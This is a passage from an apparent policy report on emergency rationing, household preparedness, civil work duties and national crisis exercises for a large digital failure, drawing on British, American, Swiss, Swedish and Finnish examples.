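Before rationing could begin, officials needed a list of the population. On 29 September 1939, less than four weeks after Britain entered the war, every householder filled in a form naming everyone who lived there. The government used these forms to issue each person an identity card and a ration book. Rationing began with butter, bacon, ham and sugar on 8 January 1940, and meat followed on 11 March (Hoare, 2023).

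Customers then registered with particular shops. A child's ration book transcribed by The National Archives has spaces for six retailers, including a butcher and a seller of cooking fats. A family could buy bacon only from its registered bacon retailer, who cut out or marked a coupon at each sale.

Officials also knew from registration how much each shop needed. The first bacon ration was four ounces a week, according to the historian Longmate. A grocer with 400 registered customers therefore needed 100 pounds a week, and a wholesaler could deliver that amount without any sales records. If 20 customers moved away, the order fell by five pounds.

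This worked well for foods that nearly everyone bought every week. For more varied goods, governments used points. Each American received points to spend alongside money. In 1943, a pound of bacon cost about 30 cents and required seven points, according to the National WWII Museum. If a food ran short, officials could raise the number of points it required without changing its price.

To get new stock, shops had to hand over the coupons or points they had collected, and wholesalers did the same with their suppliers. A grocer who sold tins worth 600 points, but let friends have 100 points' worth without giving up any points, could replace only 500 points' worth. Shopkeepers therefore had a reason to enforce the rules even when no inspector was watching.

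Rationing on paper took a great deal of labour. The American government printed 180 million copies of its first ration book and issued 123 million between 4 and 7 May 1942, according to the University of Delaware. Schoolteachers did much of the registration, and thousands of local boards, staffed largely by volunteers, dealt with lost books and special cases. Britain's Ministry of Food eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Households had paperwork too, and by the end of the war a Swiss railway worker's family with two teenagers received 22 food cards a month, according to the Swiss National Museum (2022).

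Nobody could measure forgery reliably, because a good forgery passed as a real coupon. But governments made illegal trade harder. British petrol coupons were valid for only one period, so drivers couldn't hoard them, according to the Museum of English Rural Life. In the United States, the letter on a petrol coupon had to match a sticker on the car's windscreen, according to NCpedia's *Gasoline coupons*. American food stamps became void if the shopper tore them out before reaching the seller, under rules reproduced on RallyPoint, a website for veterans.

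A ration coupon gave its holder only the right to buy. In Switzerland between 1917 and 1919, many people could not afford their full ration, and a lucrative trade in ration cards developed, according to MoneyMuseum. The same could happen in a digital failure if wages stopped, so a rationing plan would need one of the payment fallbacks. Shops would also need enough goods to honour the coupons. British women who dreaded rationing in 1940 remembered coupons from the previous war that no shop could fill.

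### America's unused petrol coupons

After Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States in 1973, the federal government set up a task force on petrol rationing and printed 4.8 billion coupons. The embargo ended in March 1974 before anyone had used the coupons, which went to an army depot in Pueblo, Colorado.

Congress ordered a permanent standby plan in 1975. The Ford administration submitted one in January 1977, and the Carter administration withdrew it. The Senate approved Carter's plan in 1979, but the House rejected it that May. Congress then asked for another.

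The U.S. Department of Energy's *Progress Report to Congress on the Standby Motor Fuel Rationing Plans* (1980) describes the final version of the plan. The department would combine the states' vehicle registration files into one national file and use it to post a ration cheque to the owner of each registered vehicle every three months. Owners would exchange the cheques for coupons at places such as banks and post offices, because coupons were too valuable to send by post. A filling station would cancel the coupons it received, deposit them in a special account, and write a redemption cheque to its supplier for the next delivery.

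The customer would therefore hold paper, but a computer would first determine who should get it. In March 1980 an internal task force at the U.S. Department of Energy warned that 15 to 20 million vehicle owners would not receive their cheques, and that 10 to 15 million people would get cheques they were not entitled to. Three months later the department told Congress that "as many as" 15 million people might miss out and 10 million might get cheques wrongly, presenting the bottom of each range as the maximum. Planned repairs to the files may explain part of the change, but the task force expected no significant improvement for nearly two years.

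The task force also expected fraud. People could falsely claim that their cheque had never arrived to get a second one. Filling station owners could resell coupons instead of cancelling them, which would earn more than selling the petrol. Officials at other agencies had told the task force that even cancelled food stamps fetched half their face value on the black market. Petrol coupons would have been a much bigger temptation, since the department valued each quarter's issue at roughly $40 billion.

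The department's estimates, in 1980 dollars, were:

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | At least 12 months | $103 million |
| Keeping the plan ready | Every year | $25–39 million |
| Starting rationing | 90 days | $464 million |
| Running it | Every three months | $474 million, or about $2 per American |

Printing the coupons would account for less than 4% of the start-up cost. State and local offices would cost $203 million, and distributing the coupons would cost $117 million.

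The plan also left out diesel. Heating oil works in a diesel engine, and the department thought it could enforce diesel rationing "only at an intolerable cost". In a digital failure this would be a serious gap, because lorries need diesel to deliver food.

The Reagan administration preferred to let prices manage shortages. It ended the main oil price and allocation controls on 28 January 1981, and the law behind them was due to expire that September (O'Donnell and Glassman, *After the EPAA*, 1981). GAO (1981) called the country "grossly unprepared" for a large loss of oil. When GAO recommended a broader set of standby measures, the Energy Department replied that its free-market approach made a mandatory program unnecessary.

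By then the old coupons were useless. Reason's *Coupon Caper* reported that all 2,000 tons were decaying and that several million coupons were missing or damaged. The government destroyed the remainder in 1984. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued that the shortages of 1974 and 1979 both vanished as soon as the government lifted its controls, but this can't be right about 1974 because the main controls lasted until 1981. The case for relying on prices is stronger than the magazine's account suggests, but it assumes that people can still pay and suppliers can still deliver.

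Planning for rationing after a nuclear attack continued into the 1980s. In October 1984 the federal emergency agency received *Rationing in a National Security Emergency* (1984), the Center for Planning and Research's new guidance for states and towns, which included plans for "islands of survival".

### Hospitals and fuel tankers first

The US Defense Production Act provides one way to carry out priority allocation. While the act's powers are in force, an authorised buyer can place a rated order by adding a priority rating, a delivery date and a signature. The supplier must normally fill that order before any unrated one, and it puts the same rating on its own orders for the parts it needs. If the government rates a hospital's order for a generator, for example, the generator maker can get a fuel pump before other customers.

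Rated orders would work on paper because each order includes its rating. But a rating doesn't increase the supply of fuel pumps, and a supplier that has lost its records may not know whether it has a pump in stock.

An older American program allocated petrol according to past purchases. Suppliers had to offer fuel to customers who had bought from them in an earlier period, with priority for defence and some other uses. GAO's *Gasoline Allocation* (1980) called the program chaotic. A cyberattack that destroyed or altered the sales records would make such a program even harder to run.

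Britain plans to reserve whole filling stations for approved organisations during a fuel shortage. Rail Delivery Group's *Planning for and Responding to National Fuel Shortages* (2026), a guide for train companies, explains how the government's confidential fuel plan would work. Fuel would go first to the tankers that supply the emergency services, then to the emergency services and designated filling stations. Staff at those stations would serve only vehicles with an approved organisation's logo. A vehicle without a logo could carry a temporary pass showing its number plate instead, but the driver would also need a photo ID from the employer.

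Staff could check all of this without a computer. The weak point is the list of stations, which the government keeps online and updates every two years, so local planners would need a printed copy. They would also need to know who makes the final choice of stations. The guide assigns it to the energy department, but the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Summary of response tools in the National Emergency Plan for Fuel* assigns it to local emergency forums.

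Approved organisations may not use the scheme for commuting. An ambulance could fill up at a reserved station, but a paramedic driving to work in a private car would have to queue with everyone else.

Each addition to a priority list leaves less for other people. In 1980, American planners added taxis, rental cars and newspaper deliveries to the previous year's list. In New Zealand, critical users, including hospitals, schools and courts, would get as much fuel as they wanted, as would food and freight companies, according to the New Zealand National Party's *Flexibility, adaptability key to Fuel Response Plan* (2026). The government would use these priorities only if the country faced losing a large share of its fuel for many months.

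Suppose a country normally uses 100 units of fuel, 30 of which go to priority users, and supply falls to 80. If priority users still get their full 30 units, everyone else gets 50 instead of 70, a cut of 29%. If priority users normally use 50 units, everyone else drops from 50 to 30, a cut of 40%. And if supply fell to 50 units, this larger priority group could take all of it. The American plan avoided this by giving most priority users less than their normal amount.

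### Limits for everyone else

The British government could limit how much fuel ordinary motorists buy per visit. Filling stations would close, set their pumps to stop at the limit and reopen the next business day. This needs no coupons or list of drivers, but the pumps' controls would have to work, and drivers with time to spare could visit several stations.

During the 2026 oil crisis, governments tried both simple and digital rationing. Myanmar's junta announced in March that private cars could drive only on alternate days, set by odd or even number plates, Reuters (2026) reported. Within three weeks the junta had added a central system of QR codes and barcodes that limited how much fuel each type of vehicle could buy, according to RANE (2026). Sri Lanka used QR codes to limit private motorists to 15 litres of petrol a week, DW reported. In July Sri Lanka also introduced an odd-even number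 plate system to manage its queues, according to Lanka Newspapers' *Sri Lanka Introduces Odd-Even Number Plate System to Manage Fuel Distribution* (2026).

A number plate rule shortens the queue on any one day but doesn't limit how much fuel each driver buys. A QR code can enforce a weekly ration at every filling station in the country, as long as the stations can reach the database.

Switzerland would first release its compulsory stocks and then reduce consumption in steps, according to the Canton of Geneva's *Emergency provisions and national economic supplies*. For electricity, the government could impose quotas on 34,000 large users, who consume about half the country's power, according to the Federal Office for National Economic Supply. Officials could keep a list of those users on paper, but rationing food to households would require a list of millions. In 1950 the Swiss government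 dealt with part of this problem by printing ration cards in advance, which it called "a simple measure of prudence," Reuters reported in *War Scare Reaction*.

Sweden has had a rationing law since 1978, and Finland's Emergency Powers Act lets ministers control the supply of goods. Even with these powers, shopkeepers would need something to collect from customers, such as a paper ration card. Swiss, Swedish and Finnish authorities all keep their population registers on computers, so they would have to issue the cards using those databases or copies printed beforehand.

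| Method | What staff check | Could it run without a database? |
|---|---|---|
| US rated orders | Rating, date and signature | Yes |
| UK reserved filling stations | Logo and photo ID | Yes, with a printed list of stations |
| UK maximum purchase | The pump stops at the limit | Yes, if the pump works |
| Number plate days | Plate and date | Yes |
| QR codes in Sri Lanka and Myanmar | Code and remaining ration | No |
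| Swiss electricity quotas | Past and present use | Possibly, with printed records and meter readings |
| Household ration books | Book, coupon and registered shop | Yes, once people have the books |

### Starting from an empty cupboard

A government that tried to start paper rationing during a digital failure would have only days to do the work that Britain did from 1936 to 1940. In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people with 20 clerks, issuing ration books would take more than ten working days if a clerk needed five minutes to question each resident, check an identity document and write out a book. If the town already had printed books and a printed list of residents, and each handover took one minute, the work would take just over two days.

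The list would go out of date. If one resident in ten moves each year, a six-month-old list would have the wrong address for about 1,000 of the town's people. If the town had set aside a few clerks for the job, they could correct those entries by hand. An older list would also help if intruders had altered the current register, since officials could compare the two.

Elections may offer a shortcut, because many countries already have polling stations, trained staff and printed lists of voters. The American planners considered voter files in 1980 but rejected them because about a third of adults were missing and the records were spread over 13,000 local offices, most of which kept them by hand. Local records kept by hand made a national computer file difficult, but they would help a town trying to work without computers. The lists would still leave out many adults, as well as children and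 foreign residents, who need food but usually can't vote.

Ration coupons would need some of the security features of paper money, because a colour printer can copy a simple coupon in seconds. Tying each customer to one shop would also help, because a grocer with a list of 400 customers would notice someone who wasn't on it. This would also suit the fixed deliveries that shops would probably need if their ordering systems had failed.

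### Coupons, prices, queues or equal parcels

Many economists would let prices rise. Higher prices make people use less and reward anyone who brings in more supplies, and officials don't have to decide whose journeys are essential. Critics object that the poor go without first. The Energy Department estimated that if petrol supplies fell by 20%, uncontrolled prices would move roughly $160 billion a year from motorists to suppliers.

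In a digital failure, high prices might persuade a haulier to make a difficult delivery or stop a shopper from buying ten loaves. But they would not repair the warehouse software, and a family with money in the bank could not pay them if it couldn't reach its account.

If the government holds prices down and does nothing else, people queue. The department expected waits of several hours at filling stations. Higher prices at least transfer money from customers to sellers, whereas nobody gains from the hours spent in a queue. Queuing needs no preparation, but it favours people with free time over nurses and lorry drivers.

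Coupons keep the official price low without the long wait. The department described the value of a coupon in a simple formula:

coupon value = free-market price − controlled price

If petrol would sell for $3.00 a gallon in a free market and the government holds it at $1.30, a one-gallon coupon is worth $1.70. A forger or a dishonest shopkeeper could make that much profit on each coupon. India had a similar problem in 2026, when diesel at filling stations was about 40 rupees a litre cheaper than bulk diesel. Industrial buyers switched to filling stations, some people resold fuel from jerrycans, and the government limited each customer to 200 litres a day, according to Asia Bulletin's *Government notifies control order to curb black marketing, hoarding of diesel* (2026).

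The American plan would have let people sell their coupons legally. The department calculated that an average household with an income below $5,000 would earn $163 a year by selling spare coupons, while one with $20,000 to $25,000 would pay $154 for extra ones. These averages suggest that the market would favour poorer households, although critics thought it would favour the rich. But the averages don't show how low-paid workers with long drives would fare, and households without a car would have no coupons to sell.

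The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1977 that prices are better than equal rations at getting goods to the people who need them most when needs differ widely and incomes are fairly equal, and that rations do better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal. This reasoning supports letting people trade petrol coupons, because a rural commuter needs far more petrol than a pensioner in a city. The case for trading bread coupons is weaker, because most people need a similar amount of bread, and a poor family that sold its coupons to pay the rent would go hungry.

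Equal parcels are even simpler. Officials give every person or household the same box, so shops don't have to count points and lorries can carry identical loads. But some people receive food they can't eat, or flour when they have no oven. R. A. Radford, an economist and former prisoner of war, described in 1945 how prisoners dealt with this problem by trading the contents of their roughly equal Red Cross parcels, using cigarettes as money.

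A country without printed ration books could probably manage only parcels and purchase limits in the first week. Even parcels would need a way to stop people from collecting twice. A street list would be enough, or the ink that many countries put on voters' fingers.

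## What would citizens have to store at home and do at work?

Even a simple food parcel scheme would take days to set up. Until then, people would live on what they had at home. The parcels would arrive only if enough people turned up for work. Governments advise households to keep supplies, and some can also order people to do particular jobs.

### Three days or a week

In late 2024 Sweden posted MSB's *In case of crisis or war* (2024) to 5.2 million households over two weeks. It was the fifth brochure of its kind since the Second World War, according to the Swedish Chamber of Commerce's *The brochure "In case of crisis or war" delivered to over five*. The brochure asks most people to manage on their own for at least a week so that help can go first to those who need it most. Each person needs at least three litres of water a day, and food that keeps without a fridge and takes little water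 to prepare. Households should also have warm bedding, a radio that works without mains power, phone numbers on paper and some cash. People who need prescription medicine should keep a month's supply, which would help if pharmacies lost their prescription database.

Many other governments ask households to keep three days' supplies. Finland advises households to prepare for 72 hours, and the European Commission's preparedness strategy of March 2025 encourages people across the EU to do the same. Britain launched its "Be Ready" campaign on 22 October 2026. The campaign's website, *Are you emergency ready?*, recommends three days' supplies and lists cyberattacks as one reason to have them. The US federal government recommends food and water for several days, with a gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day.

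Sweden's civil defence agency, now called MCF, says in *Basics of home preparedness* that it chose the longer period of a week because society should have had time to gather its resources by then. It adds that 72 hours is better than nothing, and gives no calculation for either figure. Neither period would cover a two-week repair like the Co-op's, but household supplies only have to last until shops can sell on paper or officials can hand out parcels. A week is a plausible estimate of how long that would take, while three days looks short.

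### What people have in the cupboard

The best recent evidence comes from the UK Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026), which surveyed 10,791 adults between February and May. About 85% said they had at least three days' food that didn't need a fridge, and 25% had a week's worth. Only 60% had three days' food that also needed no cooking, down from 66% a year earlier.

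The right figure depends on what fails. If tills and warehouses stopped but electricity and gas still worked, people could boil their pasta, and 85% would be more accurate. In a power cut, many could not cook it, since only 19% had a camping stove.

The answers on water show how much people can overestimate their supplies. Some 37% said they had enough bottled water for three days, defined as at least nine litres per person. When asked how many litres they had, only 4% had enough for three days, and 82% had less than one day's supply. Surveys that only measure whether people feel prepared, or own "supplies", probably overstate readiness too.

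The American figures on preparedness need to be read carefully. In FEMA's 2024 survey, 83% of respondents had taken at least three preparedness steps, but only 32% were confident that these would help in a disaster, according to The News International's *What happens if the internet goes down for good?* (2026). Risk and Resilience Hub's *Are Americans Prepared for Disasters?* reports that a year earlier, 57% had taken three or more steps and 51% believed they were prepared. Americans are unlikely to have changed so much in one year, so the survey probably counted steps differently. FEMA's list has also included signing up for alerts and insuring property, which don't provide food, so the low confidence may be realistic. The Pediatric Pandemic Network's *2024 National Preparedness Report* adds that few respondents could last more than two weeks without water or power.

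A June 2025 survey for the Danish grocers' association DSK, published as *Under halvdelen af danskerne har taget ”prepping” til sig*, found that 95% of Danes knew of the official advice to some extent, but only 40% of households had built up the recommended store. Grocers sell these supplies, but DSK would have little reason to understate how many people had bought them.

### People who can't store a week's supplies

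Money was the most common obstacle in the British survey. Some 29% said they couldn't afford to spend extra on preparing, and 18% said they had no space. A family of four following the Swedish advice would have to store 84 litres of water, which is a lot in a small flat.

For *Klar til kriser?* (2026), the Danish Red Cross surveyed 2,137 parents in poorer households who had received its Christmas aid. Half had little or no food and drink in reserve, though only 34% of those approached completed the survey, so the true share could be higher or lower. Similarly, Örebro University in Sweden reports that the people most engaged with household preparedness tend to be those whom others already expect to cope without public help.

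The official advice for people who can't store a week's supplies is to do what they can. MCF suggests a cheap battery radio, a few extra items of food the family already eats, some filled water bottles, and sharing more expensive equipment with neighbours. The British government designed its campaign with charities that work with food bank users and people in insecure housing, according to the Cabinet Office's *Households encouraged to take small, simple steps to stay prepared* (2026). The government also urges people who may need extra help to join the Priority Services Register, a free scheme that water, gas and electricity companies use to identify them. The companies would need a printed copy of the register if their systems failed.

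The British campaign has had a mixed reception. PoliticsHome's *Government Criticised Over 'Lacklustre' National Resilience Campaign Launch* (2026) reported complaints within a day of its launch, and the government says much of the advice is unchanged since 2024. The campaign will run for three years, and more people may hear of it. But the Danish figures suggest that publicity alone will leave many households without supplies. To reach the poorest households, a government would probably have to give them supplies or store food near where they live.

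### Why other people's tins matter

Household stores are useful even if only some people keep them. People who buy extra food in ordinary weeks, when shops can soon replace it, need to buy less if the warehouses fail, which leaves more for others.

Suppose every household in a town normally buys one day's food each day. On the morning deliveries stop, they all try to buy three extra days' worth, so the shops face four days' demand at once. If 60% of households already had those three days' food at home and bought only their usual amount, demand would fall to 2.2 days' worth. The shops would still be busy, but they might not run out. Some well-stocked households would buy extra anyway, which would reduce the benefit.

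Water would be harder to supply. A town of 20,000 people needs 60,000 litres of drinking water a day at the Swedish rate. If its residents had stored as little bottled water as the British respondents, officials would still have to supply about 57,600 litres of that on the third day.

### Sweden's civil duty

Everyone living in Sweden, including foreign nationals, and all Swedish citizens abroad have a total defence duty from the year they turn 16 to the end of the year they turn 70. They can meet it through military service, civil duty or general national service. Civil duty (*civilplikt*) applies to people the state has enrolled for a particular civilian role in war, such as rescue work, usually after training them for it.

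In the 1990s the government wanted to train about 5,000 people a year for civil duty and eventually 10,000, but the number peaked at around 3,500 in 1999, according to the Christian Democrats. Civil duty was inactive from 2010 until the government revived it in stages, according to its July 2026 bill on civil defence staffing. In December 2023 it brought back refresher training for municipal rescue services and for electricity production and networks. In October 2024 it added basic courses of up to 60 days in both fields. Since January 2026 the duty has applied in full, across 19 kinds of civil defence work.

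Few workers have been trained so far. *Nästa steg för utökad civilplikt* (2025), slides from the defence ministry (Försvarsdepartementet), reported that 1,300 rescue workers had taken refresher training between September 2024 and December 2025, with a target of 3,000 by the end of 2027. The first course for electricity workers took place only in November 2025, with a target of 1,000 people by 2028.

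The largest planned expansion is in the rescue services, where MCF (2026) expects 16,000 civil conscripts to double the wartime staff by 2035. MSB said about 3,000 people with earlier training were already enrolled, leaving 13,000 to recruit through the same examination the army uses. Basic training should begin in 2027, so Sweden would have to train roughly 1,400 people a year. It trained more than twice as many civil conscripts in 1999, so the goal seems achievable. An ordinary rescue worker's course will last 90 to 110 days under MSB (2025) regulations.

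The state recruits electricity workers differently because it wants people who already have the skills. The grid operator, Svenska kraftnät (2025), has written to people with suitable qualifications to say that it may consider them for civil duty. It does not consider anyone who already has a wartime posting.

Coping with a digital failure would also take other skills. An official inquiry, Utredningen om det civila försvarets personalförsörjning, called for civil duty in five areas: rescue services, electricity, health care, electronic communications and guarding. It stressed that civil duty was not a general solution. The government has since opened the duty to cybersecurity work, which could speed up repairs. But nobody appears to be training civil conscripts to run a warehouse from a printed list or pay wages by hand, so those tasks would fall to the people who normally do them with a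 computer.

### The duty to stay in one's job

General national service, which applies only during heightened alert, is meant to keep such people at work. A worker can fulfil it by staying in the same job, serving under a volunteer agreement, or doing work that the public employment service assigns. Anyone who deliberately stays away can be fined or imprisoned for up to a year if their absence seriously harms the work. People who stay in their jobs keep their normal pay and conditions.

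The brochure tells people without a wartime posting to "go to work as usual" during an alert. The law is slower. Before an ordinary employee of a private company has a legal duty to stay, the following must happen:

1. The government declares heightened alert.
2. The government orders general national service, for the whole country or only for a particular region or activity. (The highest alarm does this automatically.)
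3. The employment service chooses the employers, or the Riksbank does so for important payment companies.
4. The same body decides which of their workers the duty covers.

Regeringen confirms that even the highest alarm doesn't oblige ordinary employees to keep working before steps three and four are complete. The employment service might therefore have to make thousands of decisions when its computers are least reliable. Most people would presumably still go to work if they could get there and had childcare.

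If a cyberattack never led to an alert, general national service wouldn't apply. The government could still call up people with a civil duty posting for standby service, but only if Sweden's defence readiness required it.

### Finland and the United States

Under Finland's Emergency Powers Act, a general work obligation can cover residents aged 18 to 67 in war or when war threatens. A narrower one covers health care workers in some other emergencies, such as a dangerous epidemic. A cyberattack alone would not let ministers impose the general obligation, even if they declared an emergency. In a digital failure short of war, most companies would therefore rely on ordinary employment contracts and the goodwill the pools have built up.

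The United States has no comparable duty for civilians. Its constitution forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, although the courts have long accepted the military draft. The government instead relies on volunteers, contractors and the National Guard, a mostly part-time military force that state governors can call up. This works well in a local disaster, because places that still have spare crews can send help. It would work less well in a national failure, when a contractor might have promised the same engineers to ten customers.

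Volunteers could help by handing out water or knocking on doors. In the Cabinet Office survey, 71% of British adults said they would help their neighbourhood recover from an emergency if it was safe. But untrained people couldn't learn to restore a power station's control system in an afternoon, whether they volunteered or were legally ordered to help.

### What the state may demand

The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour but exempts military service, normal civic duties and service in an emergency "threatening the life or well-being of the community". The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention on forced labour has a similar exception for war, famine, epidemics and other threats to the population. These exceptions would probably cover compulsory work during a digital failure that stopped food or medicine, but probably not an order forcing programmers to rebuild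 a company's advertising system.

Under Swedish law, people can't appeal against a wartime posting or against an order that threatens a fine if they withhold information about themselves. One Swedish appeal court asked whether barring appeals against these information orders was compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government replied that the question lay outside its bill. However, an employer can't dismiss workers for carrying out their duty, and the employment service can't make them use weapons without their consent.

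### One person, two posts

Even if an employer's wartime plan lists enough staff, some of them may also be committed elsewhere. For example, a hospital might list 200 nurses, but if 15 are also army reservists and ten work extra shifts at a care home that has listed them too, it might have only 175 when the alert comes. The hospital couldn't use general national service to keep its reservists, because military service and civil duty take precedence over it. American employers have the same problem when their police officers, nurses or computer specialists are also in the National Guard.

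Under Swedish rules, nobody should have more than one wartime task. Employers can check names against a register kept by the conscription agency, Plikt- och prövningsverket, and many already register their staff there. The July 2026 bill would make registration compulsory from January 2027 for employers that must have a wartime organisation.

The official inquiry had wanted to register only outside volunteers. It thought that listing every employee would burden employers, collect more personal data than necessary and possibly create a security risk. The National Board of Health and Welfare feared that registration would be symbolic and give false reassurance, since it has no legal effect. But the government pointed out that if employees weren't registered, people with two jobs could appear in two plans without anyone noticing. I think the government has the better argument, and that most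 employers would agree, at least for services such as hospitals.

The employment service said that deciding who does what in wartime is the hard part, and that entering the names afterwards takes little extra effort.

A register can show that two organisations need the same person, but the bill sets no binding method for deciding between them. The government rejected a proposal to let the conscription agency decide even the easy cases. The government also warned that a wartime organisation would become symbolic if its staff didn't get the necessary training and exercises.

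### Calling people up without phones or registers

People who already have a posting would be the easiest to reach. Sweden's emergency alarm sounds for 30 seconds, pauses for 15 and repeats for five minutes. When they hear it, they go straight to their assigned place without waiting for a call or text message. Everyone else should go indoors and listen to the public radio channel P4. This would work with every phone network down, provided that the sirens and transmitters had power and people had a suitable radio. In Britain, only 23% of adults in the Cabinet Office survey had a battery-powered, solar or wind-up FM radio.

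The alarm means Sweden is at war or in immediate danger of it, so officials couldn't sound it just to call in electricians after a cyberattack. They would have to use radio announcements, letters or messengers, and would need to know whom to call in. MSB's *Nu aktiveras civilplikten inom räddningstjänstområdet* says that rescue workers receive postings in their home county. A fire station could therefore keep a short printed list of names and addresses and send someone round by car.

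Assigning people new work would be much harder without the registers. The July bill would let the conscription agency demand details of people's education and professional licences from employers, schools and public bodies, which would help it find retired nurses or former grid engineers. If the database holding those details failed, local officials would have to ask for such people over the radio and check their papers when they arrived.

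For most workers, the brochure's instruction to go to work as usual is the best fallback because it requires no list. Some would be unable to do their jobs without computers. A municipality that had prepared for this could send them to the town hall to copy ration lists or take down orders by hand.

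## What have exercises and real nationwide failures shown?

Governments hold many exercises about cyberattacks and power cuts, but in most of them people discuss an imaginary failure, or act out their response, while their own computers stay on. So clerks sent to a town hall to copy ration lists would probably be doing the job for the first time. Recent nationwide failures were a harder test, but they either ended within a day or left much of the digital equipment working.

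### Finland's crisis games

More than 180 organisations signed up for TIETO24, the 2024 round of Finland's national exercise, according to *TIETO24 exercise develops society’s preparedness for hybrid threats* (2024), a notice from the country's supply agency, Huoltovarmuuskeskus. The theme was energy and the transport it depends on. After training days in the spring, crisis teams from companies and public authorities role-played a large disruption from 8 to 10 October. They logged events, reported incidents to the authorities and shared information with other companies. Student journalists also took part. An Estonian observer quoted in Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Observers of the TIETO24 exercise* (2024) praised the players for correcting inaccurate information.

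The official review, Huoltovarmuusorganisaatio's *TIETO24-Harjoituskertomus* (2024), reports that about 750 people were named to take part and 668 of them played. (A later page by Technology Industries of Finland gives 850 for the same exercise.) As many as 85% of those who gave feedback found something to improve in their organisation's plans for disruptions. They wanted better procedures for crisis communication and for sharing and analysing information. The organisers also saw a need to reserve scarce resources for a crisis and to clarify the supply agency's own role in one. The companies had volunteered for the exercise, so the plans of those that stayed away are probably worse.

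According to the review, the exercise met its goals well or moderately, but the organisers had set no quality standard for those goals and did not assess quality. Participants gave scores of 3.8 or 3.9 out of 5 for how well the exercise covered its main topics, and 3.0 for international cooperation. These scores don't measure whether a company would have kept its lorries moving. Some authorities did not play their real role and, as in earlier rounds, there were complaints that players arrived unprepared.

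The organisers chose food and water as the focus of the 2026 exercise. More than 180 organisations signed up again, according to Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *TIETO26 exercise strengthens cooperation in case of emergencies* (2026). The scenario combined long-lasting attacks on Finland with a possible military threat. Teknologiateollisuus' *As the global threat level rises, the TIETO26 exercise strengthens preparedness* gives an example in which packaging production in eastern Finland stops, shelves empty, and companies have to find other factories, perhaps in Sweden or Estonia. Before the exercise, Teknologiateollisuus also reported that planners were considering simulating the use of the Emergency Powers Act.

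The game was scheduled for October and the debriefing for November. The organisers do not appear to have published results by early December. The 2024 review came out two months after that year's game, so a review of this round may follow soon. Both rounds were games for crisis managers, so a food company's team could decide to run a depot on paper without any depot having to do it.

### Cyber Storm and GridEx

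The American national cyber exercise of April 2024 also focused on food. Over three days, more than 2,200 people from over 200 organisations, including 30 private ones in food and farming, responded to an attack by a fictional group called the NS9 Snakes. Most took part from their usual workplaces. In the scenario, the attackers exploited badly configured cloud services, which are computers and software that companies rent over the internet.

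CISA's published review, *Cyber Storm IX* (2024), reports that some organisations discovered during the exercise that their main means of communication didn't work and that they had no backup on record. Others depended on a system expert who was absent, or had inexperienced staff on the help desk. Most participants had never looked closely at the contracts setting out how their cloud provider would help them. Providers had people ready to answer questions but received far fewer than they expected.

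One reason was that some organisations had not yet discovered a cloud intrusion when the exercise ended. The exercise therefore couldn't show how long they would take to rebuild. The players' ideas for a backup channel included Slack, an online messaging service, which would help a company whose own network was down but not one that had lost its internet connection. Players only simulated their responses, so food companies did not have to take real orders by hand.

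GridEx is a similar exercise for electricity. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, runs it every two years, most recently in November 2025. Utilities spend two days responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks while the real grid keeps running, and senior executives and officials separately discuss a severe scenario. Earlier rounds drew attention to how much utilities depend on telephone and data networks during repairs.

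### Longer exercises, and some with real movement

Switzerland has come closer to practising for a long emergency. For about three weeks in November 2014, federal and cantonal crisis teams worked through a simulated power shortage that coincided with an influenza pandemic. The exercise showed how badly the authorities would struggle to reach one another without electricity, and strengthened the case for a protected national data network. But it was a staff exercise, and nobody cut the power to a real factory or asked an office to work without computers.

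In Germany's two-day LÜKEX 23 exercise in September 2023, federal and state crisis teams practised keeping the government working after a cyberattack on its systems. The exercise tested continuity of government more than the supply of food or money. Sweden's Total Defence Exercise 2020 was the first of its kind in more than 30 years, and much of it consisted of seminars and staff exercises spread over many months. The pandemic disrupted it and stopped the large military field exercise planned alongside it. Neither country appears to have made its agencies do their ordinary work on paper for several days.

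*EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (European Commission, 2026) describes a two-day exercise in June 2026 in which about 5,000 experts responded to a simulated attack on those networks. *Institucijų atstovai „Vyčio skliauto“ pratybose akcentuoja koordinavimo, maisto rezervo stygių* (Biržietis, 2026) reports that after a Lithuanian mobilisation exercise in October 2026, officials pointed to poor coordination between institutions in a cyberattack and a lack of food reserves. The finding about food reserves is useful because it identifies a physical shortage, which better information sharing can't fix.

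In September 2026, people in the Finnish city of Kuopio physically rehearsed a scenario in which cyberattacks had disrupted power and water while Russia threatened missile strikes. Three universities received an alert at 11:30, and students had half an hour to reach a shelter cut into the rock (Harsányi, 2026, *Európa legnagyobb polgári védelmi gyakorlatát tartotta Finnország egy sziklába vájt óvóhelyen*). More than 2,000 people took part over two days, and hundreds slept there on trestle beds (Burrows, 2026, *With a wary eye on Russia, Finland runs Europe's largest civil defense*). Weeks later, over 10,000 people from nearly 500 organisations practised moving the population (STT, 2026, *Suomessa harjoitellaan parhaillaan väestönsiirtoja valtakunnallisessa valmiusharjoituksessa*). Exercises like these can test whether a shelter has enough beds and toilets, but not whether the city's shops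 could sell food that evening.

| Exercise | Length | What people did | Did they work without digital systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIETO24, Finland | 3-day game | Crisis teams played roles | No |
| TIETO26, Finland | 3-day game | Same format | Not by design; no published results |
| Cyber Storm IX, US | 3 days | Staff simulated their response | No |
| GridEx, US and Canada, 2025 | 2 days | Utilities responded to simulated attacks | No; the grid kept running |
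| Swiss power-shortage exercise, 2014 | About 3 weeks | Crisis teams did staff work | No |
| LÜKEX 23, Germany | 2 days | Crisis teams did staff work | No |
| Total Defence Exercise 2020, Sweden | Many months, in parts | Mostly seminars and staff exercises | Apparently not |
| Kuopio shelter exercise, Finland, 2026 | 2 days | People moved into a shelter | Only in the scenario |

### Why organisers leave the computers on

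Switching off a working system for an exercise can do the same harm as the attack the exercise is meant to prepare for. A hospital that turned off its records for a week might give a patient the wrong medicine, and a dairy that stopped its control system would have to pour away milk. In November 2026 Finland's supply agency, Huoltovarmuuskeskus, and a university centre announced a simulated factory network where manufacturers can practise. The agency's *Valmistavan teollisuuden kyberuhkiin varautumiseen vahvistusta uudella harjoitusympäristöllä* (2026) quotes its specialist Julia Fomin as saying that companies can't test these situations in real production.

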